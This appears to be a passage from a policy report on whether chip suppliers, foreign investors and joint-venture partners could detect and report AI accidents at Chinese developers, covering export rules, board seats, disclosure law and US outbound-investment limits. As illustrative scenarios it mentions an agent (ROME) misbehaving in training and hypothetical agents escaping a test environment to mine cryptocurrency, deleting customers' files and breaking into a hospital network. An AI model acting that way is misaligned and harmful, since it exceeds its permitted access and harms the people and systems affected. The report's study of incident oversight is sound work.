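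Nvidia denied the accusation within a week. It wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It repeated the denial that December when it announced its monitoring software, and stressed that the software could read a chip's condition but not change how the chip worked. Customers can also inspect the code of the part of the software they install.

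The regulator may have had a commercial motive, since the accusation also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips. Either way, the dispute is a fair guide to how Beijing would treat a warning from Nvidia. If Nvidia reported an accident at a Chinese laboratory, officials would probably take the report as proof that American chips are used to spy on their owners, even if the laboratory's staff had told an Nvidia support engineer about the accident by phone. Nvidia would have to weigh that reaction before deciding whether to report an accident.

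For the same reason, Chinese developers are unlikely to accept monitoring that would reveal more. Software that recorded an agent's actions and sent the record to an American company would be far more useful for detecting incidents than a temperature reading, but it would also be close to what the regulator accused Nvidia of in 2025.

### Would a supplier have to ask Washington for permission?

Framatome told Washington about the problem at Taishan because it needed a US licence to help. A chip supplier would seldom have that reason to report an incident, because US export rules do not seem to require a licence for ordinary technical help to a Chinese AI developer.

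The rules control goods, software and "technology", meaning certain kinds of technical information. According to WilmerHale, the Commerce Department's old advice exempted rented computing power because the provider sent the customer none of these. By the same reasoning, an engineer who explains how to spread a training run over more chips needs a licence only if the explanation includes controlled information. Moolenaar did not allege that Nvidia's help to DeepSeek was illegal, and he would surely have mentioned a breach of the licensing rules if he had found one.

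Americans need a licence to support certain weapons and military-intelligence work in China, whatever they supply. A company also needs a licence to send controlled technology to an organisation on the Entity List, which has included the developer Zhipu AI since January 2025. If Zhipu asked Nvidia for help with a failing system, and the help involved such technology, Nvidia might have to describe the problem to the Commerce Department, much as Framatome described the damaged fuel.

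Chip sales need a licence, but a supplier applies for it before shipping the chips, and so before any accident involving them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out what an exporter must certify to have a sale of H200s to China considered case by case. Among other things, the exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait for their chips and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. It must also list remote users from China and several other countries. The bureau therefore learns who will use the chips, but the listed conditions do not require anyone to report accidents.

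Repairs may not prompt a message either. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the bureau said in May 2026 that its new guidance did not, until further notice, require genuine data-centre operators to stop using or servicing their advanced chips.

The AI chip rules have no evident counterpart to the 48-hour emergency route in the nuclear rules, Part 810. The closest provision in the export regulations is a note that exempts information exchanged in response to a cyber incident from some controls on hacking technology. It might cover advice about an AI agent that had broken into a network. But this exemption removes the need for a licence, so a supplier that relied on it would have no reason to notify the US government. Under the nuclear route, the government gets a warning because the company must notify it before going ahead.

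Congress may soon create something closer to the Taishan arrangement for chipmaking machines. The Match Act, also attached to the defence bill, would require companies such as the Dutch firm ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China, Eastland reported. An earlier version would have banned the servicing. To get permission, ASML might have to explain a fault at a Chinese chip factory to American officials. This could reveal an industrial accident but is unlikely to reveal one involving an AI model.

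### Fewer American chips

Nvidia's legal business in China has shrunk to almost nothing. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the three months to 25 October 2026, or about 2 per cent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips and planned no further shipments. Its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips were already barred from China.

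Beijing had also been refusing the chips. Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, and several large internet firms had obtained about 10,000 each. But around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported that Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

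These figures understate how many American chips Chinese developers use. Chips from earlier years still work, and smuggled and rented ones are not counted as sales to China. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites an allegation by Culper Research that more than 20 per cent of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year still came from China, through smuggling and Southeast Asian middlemen. Culper is a short-seller, which profits if Nvidia's shares fall, so its estimate may be too high. In any case, buyers of smuggled chips are unlikely to ask Nvidia for help with them.

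Nvidia has so little revenue left in China that it has less to lose by speaking up. It can also easily reach American officials, since it deals with the Commerce Department constantly and has just created a national security team. But it will have less to tell them as Chinese developers move to domestic chips, especially Huawei's.

The supplier's engineers will then be Chinese as well. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Huawei had sent a team to DeepSeek's office to help it train a new model on Huawei's chips, and that the training still failed. If an agent had misbehaved during one of those attempts, Huawei's engineers would have been well placed to hear about it, but no foreign company would have been present.

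## What investors and joint-venture partners could see and report

A Chinese developer that replaces Nvidia's engineers with Huawei's can still have foreign shareholders. Fonterra learned about the melamine through its three directors on Sanlu's board, and a foreign investor with a board seat at a Chinese AI developer might hear of an accident the same way. But few foreign investors seem to have board seats, and those that do have good reasons to keep quiet.

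### Who sits on the board

MiniMax, a Shanghai company that trains AI models, listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, so it has to name its directors and large shareholders. It did so that August in its *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). Apart from the founders, who hold their shares through their own companies, the document lists only one of the nine directors as working for a large shareholder. He is Chen Yingjie, a managing director at Alibaba, which owned 11.36 per cent of MiniMax.

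Alibaba had less power than that stake suggests. The founders' special shares carry ten votes each on most matters, which gave the chief executive, Yan Junjie, about 69 per cent of the votes and left Alibaba with less than 4. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* called Alibaba, Tencent and two other investors the controlling shareholders, but the *Definitions* chapter of MiniMax's draft listing document applies that term only to Yan and his holding companies.

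Alibaba also rents computers to MiniMax, which spent $75.9 million on Alibaba's cloud in 2025 and has asked its shareholders to approve up to $300 million for 2026. If a MiniMax agent misbehaved during training as ROME did, Alibaba might get the security alerts as the host and hear management's explanation as a director. No foreign partner is known to have both roles at a leading Chinese developer.

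MiniMax's foreign investors have less access to its board. Funds run by IDG, a venture capital firm that began as the Chinese arm of an American publisher, held about 4 per cent of the company. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority backed the listing, according to The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax’s IPO* (2026). South Korea's Mirae Asset reportedly did too, according to SiliconANGLE's *MiniMax moves toward Hong Kong IPO* (2025). By August neither the Abu Dhabi authority nor Mirae held enough shares to appear on MiniMax's list of large shareholders.

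Zhipu AI listed in Hong Kong a day before MiniMax. It raised about HK$4.35 billion, more than two-thirds of it from 11 investors who had agreed in advance to buy shares, according to Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised on the sale. Its earlier backers include the oil company Saudi Aramco and its venture fund Prosperity7, according to Caproasia.

Aramco is mostly owned by the Saudi state, and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority is wholly owned by Abu Dhabi's government. Either could therefore pass news of an incident to its government more directly than Fonterra, which first had to approach an embassy. But they would have to learn of the incident themselves, and a small shareholder in a listed company learns little before the public does.

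Investors in private companies can get more information. Venture funds often negotiate a board seat, regular accounts and the right to inspect the books. Hong Kong's exchange generally makes such special rights end when a company lists, so that all shareholders get information at the same time. A foreign fund is therefore more likely to have access like Fonterra's at an unlisted developer, as Moonshot still was when MiniMax listed. The contracts that would show whether a fund has such access are normally confidential.

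### What Volkswagen can see

Carmakers have closer ties to Chinese AI than most funds do. In 2023 Volkswagen agreed to buy 4.99 per cent of XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars with driver-assistance software, and to take an observer seat on XPeng's board, according to Volkswagen's *More e-models for fast-growing e-mobility market in China*. XPeng announced that the shares cost about $705.6 million and that the observer has no vote. But an observer can usually hear what directors hear, and Fonterra had votes at Sanlu and still did not get a recall.

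Volkswagen's engineers may learn more than its observer does. Volkswagen and XPeng have been developing cars together, along with the electronics and software that run them, and in a 2024 filing XPeng credited "engineers from both parties" with progress on the work. An engineer who tests shared software would notice faults in it, but would have no particular reason to see the rest of XPeng's AI work.

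Volkswagen has an even stronger position in Carizon, a joint venture with Horizon Robotics, which makes chips and software for driver assistance. Volkswagen's software subsidiary owns 60 per cent of Carizon, so it can demand records that Fonterra could only request. It would also share the blame for an accident, as ConocoPhillips did in Bohai Bay.

| Foreign partner | Chinese company | Stake | Place on the board |
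|---|---|---|---|
| Fonterra, in 2008 | Sanlu | 43 per cent | Three of seven directors |
| Volkswagen | Carizon | 60 per cent | Majority owner |
| Volkswagen | XPeng | 4.99 per cent when it invested | One observer, no vote |
| IDG funds | MiniMax | About 4 per cent | None listed |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | MiniMax | Under 4 per cent | None listed |

A carmaker's access is most useful for learning about road accidents, which police, passengers and passers-by can also see. It would reveal little about an agent that escaped from a test environment at Zhipu or MiniMax.

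### What a listed company must publish

A shareholder without a board seat depends on what the company publishes. Hong Kong law requires a listed company to publish inside information as soon as reasonably practicable. Inside information means specific facts about the company that people who trade its shares do not generally know, and that would probably affect the share price materially if they did.

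Most Chinese companies listed in New York, such as Alibaba, file as foreign companies. They use Form 6-K for current reports, which mostly repeat what they have published, or had to publish, elsewhere. American companies must report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but foreign ones have no fixed deadline.

MiniMax's figures indicate where the Hong Kong threshold might be. The company spent $252.8 million on research in 2025, which was 319.8 per cent of its revenue, so its revenue was about $79 million. Its July 2026 share sale valued the company at about $12 billion.

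Suppose one of its agents escapes a test environment and spends a weekend mining cryptocurrency on 100 rented chips, at $3 per chip per hour. The bill comes to

100 × 48 × $3 = $14,400,

or about a millionth of the company's value. If no customer notices and no regulator intervenes, MiniMax could reasonably decide that it has nothing to announce.

Suppose the agent deletes customers' files, and the authorities order MiniMax to withdraw its products for three months. The company would lose about $20 million in sales (a quarter of its annual revenue) and probably some customers for good. It would almost certainly have to disclose this publicly.

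A harder case is a company's AI agent breaking into a hospital's network without anyone outside the company noticing. The break-in has cost the company nothing directly so far, but investors who knew about it would expect fines or a ban and would probably sell, so the company should probably disclose it. But the company makes that judgement itself, at least at first, and could easily persuade itself that the break-in is minor. Alibaba Cloud said it had misjudged the severity of the Log4j flaw, and it had much less reason to play down that flaw than this company would have to play down the break-in.

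The law also has exceptions. A company may hold back a trade secret as long as the secret stays confidential, and Hong Kong's regulator can waive the duty to disclose where publishing would break a law outside Hong Kong, which might include China's secrecy laws.

Routine filings are unlikely to fill the gap. In the August document, MiniMax's directors confirmed that there had been no material adverse change in its "financial or trading position" since the end of 2025. They could truthfully have confirmed the same thing after an incident like the cryptocurrency weekend. Alibaba is listed in both New York and Hong Kong, but the public learned about ROME from a technical paper.

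### Luckin Coffee, 2020

Investors have exposed a Chinese company before. Luckin Coffee, a fast-growing coffee-shop chain, listed on the American exchange Nasdaq in May 2019. On 31 January 2020 Muddy Waters, an American short seller (a firm that bets on share prices falling), published an anonymous 89-page report that accused Luckin of inventing sales. Muddy Waters had not written the report but found it credible, and had bet against Luckin's shares.

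The investigators had sent about 1,500 people to Luckin's shops. They filmed more than 11,000 hours of customers coming and going and collected more than 25,000 receipts. They concluded from the footage and receipts that Luckin had inflated the number of items it sold per shop by at least 69 per cent in one quarter and 88 per cent in the next.

Luckin denied this on 3 February. On 2 April, 62 days after the report came out, it announced that an internal investigation had found made-up sales, and its shares lost about three-quarters of their value that day. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later alleged that Luckin had fabricated about 2.12 billion yuan, or $311 million, in sales, according to a case record at NYU Law.

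Luckin overstated its revenue by 28 per cent in one quarter and 45 per cent in another, and raised more than $864 million from investors during the fraud, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2020). In December 2020, five months after its shares left Nasdaq, it agreed to pay a $180 million penalty, according to the SEC's *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million Penalty* (2020).

The short sellers may not deserve all the credit for exposing Luckin's fraud. Caixin's *Luckin Coffee to Pay $180 Million to Settle U.S. Securities Fraud Case* (2020) reports that Luckin came forward after an external audit caught the fraud, even though employees had built a fake operations database and altered bank records. Auditors would have examined the 2019 accounts that spring anyway, but by then they had read a detailed public accusation, which must have made it harder to accept Luckin's records at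 face value.

The method worked because anyone could walk into a Luckin shop and count customers, and because the people who paid for the counting stood to profit when they published. They also had no contract with Luckin and no seat on its board, and they had not promised to keep anything confidential.

### Could short sellers investigate an AI laboratory?

Investigators cannot film a training run from the street, but they can look for traces that agents leave on other people's websites, the nearest equivalent to Luckin's receipts. Swarmchasers spotted Tencent's agents this way. Investigators could also test a developer's products or released models. None of these methods would reveal an accident that stayed on the developer's own machines, such as the mining weekend.

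Short sellers could more plausibly profit now than before 2026, because Zhipu and MiniMax have shares that investors might be able to bet against. But short sellers make money only if the share price falls, and investors might ignore a near miss that alarms safety researchers. One accident would hardly move the share price of a company as large as Tencent or Alibaba. Private developers have no traded shares to bet against.

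Hong Kong is also a harder place than New York to publish such a report. In 2016 a tribunal there barred the American short seller Andrew Left from trading in the city for five years for a report in which he called the property company Evergrande insolvent. (Evergrande defaulted in 2021.) Regulators are right to be wary of short sellers, who have a reason to exaggerate, but the case would give an investigator who was unsure about a laboratory a reason not to publish. Anyone hired to collect evidence inside China would also have to worry about the espionage law and raids like those on consultancies in 2023.

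### Why an investor would keep quiet

Unlike the people who investigated Luckin, an investor with a board seat has a director who owes duties to the company, including confidentiality, and its contract usually has confidentiality terms too. If the investor learns of an unpublished accident that would move the share price, it generally cannot sell its shares until the news is out, because selling earlier would be insider dealing.

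An investor that disclosed an accident would lose money if the news lowered the value of its stake. A one-fifth fall in the value of a holding the size of Volkswagen's original stake in XPeng would be a loss of about $140 million. A patient investor might still want the accident disclosed, since a hidden one can grow into something worse. But it would probably start by pressing the management in private, as Fonterra did.

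Chinese rules make it harder for investors and auditors to get evidence out of the country. Rules that took effect on 31 March 2023, alongside new measures on overseas listings, require a company to get approval before it gives state secrets or the work secrets of government bodies to foreign banks, auditors or regulators. Auditors must also keep working papers produced in mainland China on the mainland unless the authorities allow the papers to be taken out. The rules treat a Hong Kong listing as an overseas one, so they would apply to an audit of Zhipu.

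A developer that is raising money has more reason to hide an accident, but also more to lose by hiding it. In July 2026 Zhipu sought around $4 billion from new shares, about seven times what it had raised in January, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). Bad news that week would have cost it a lot of money. But investors who buy shares while a company conceals a serious accident may sue it later, so its lawyers and banks have a reason to ask about accidents before the sale.

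### The American withdrawal

Some American investors who might once have had a board seat have left. HongShan, one of Zhipu's backers, was the Chinese arm of the Californian venture firm Sequoia Capital until the two announced in 2023 that they would separate. The announcement came before any American ban on such investments took effect, though political pressure against them was already strong.

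The US Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program took effect on 2 January 2025. It bans some investments in Chinese AI developers, requires investors to report others and does not restrict the rest, depending on what the AI is for and how much computing went into its training. Under the computing test, an American must report an investment in a company that trains a model with more than 10²³ operations, and cannot invest if the model uses more than 10²⁵.

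Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token a model learns from. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is above the first limit and below the second. If computing were the only test, an American could have invested in a company training such a model, provided they notified the Treasury.

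On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed replacing these categories with a single ban. It would bar Americans from making covered investments in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, whatever the system's power or purpose (Holland & Knight, *No Quantum Of Solace*, 2026). A company that builds an agent on top of someone else's model would also count as a developer.

The proposal was not yet in force at the start of December. The Treasury was taking comments until 7 December, and Congress wants final rules by 13 March 2027. Until then the old rules apply. The new rules would not undo earlier investments, but they would stop most investors from adding money to them, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026). If a venture fund cannot join later rounds, its share of the company shrinks, and it may eventually lose its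 board seat.

Americans could still buy shares on a stock exchange. The ban would mainly cover investments in private companies and investments that carry governance rights, according to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). So an American could own a few shares in MiniMax and read its announcements, but probably could not take a board seat at Moonshot. The ban would probably also apply to an American carmaker that wanted an observer at XPeng, as Volkswagen has.

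### Does the withdrawal cost information?

People who worry about the withdrawal can point out that board seats are scarce and hard to replace. An American director at a private Chinese developer would hear management explain its problems several times a year, and would know whom to call in Washington, which others in the room might not.

The US government would also lose information. The Treasury received about 100 notifications of investments in Chinese chips and AI in the program's first 21 months, according to US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). A flat ban on AI investments would end the AI notifications. These don't cover accidents, but officials can use them to see which Americans have a stake in which developer, and so whom to ask if they hear a rumour of an accident.

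Supporters of the ban can answer that investors saw little anyway. Sanlu kept complaints from Fonterra for months, even though Fonterra had a large stake and directors on Sanlu's board. It would be easier to keep such information from a venture fund with a tenth of that stake, and no foreign investor is publicly known to have reported an accident at a Chinese AI developer. Supporters also have an aim unrelated to incidents. Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that capital can speed up military capabilities just as technology transfer can.

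The proposal would also let anyone confidentially give the Treasury information about the Chinese companies it covers, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The Treasury presumably wants help deciding which companies fall under the ban, but a fund that invested lawfully before the ban could use the same channel to report an accident. The fund would still have to accept the loss on its shares and the legal risk to its staff in China.

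The sceptics are probably right about most investors. A pension fund has no inside information about MiniMax to lose when it sells its shares. The loss would come from the few funds with directors on the boards of private developers, which publish the least, and the proposed ban directly targets investments of that kind. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who announced the proposal, also leads the American side of the talks with Beijing on an incident channel. If the channel works, he will receive Chinese reports of AI accidents, but the ban would leave fewer Americans able to tell him whether those reports are complete.
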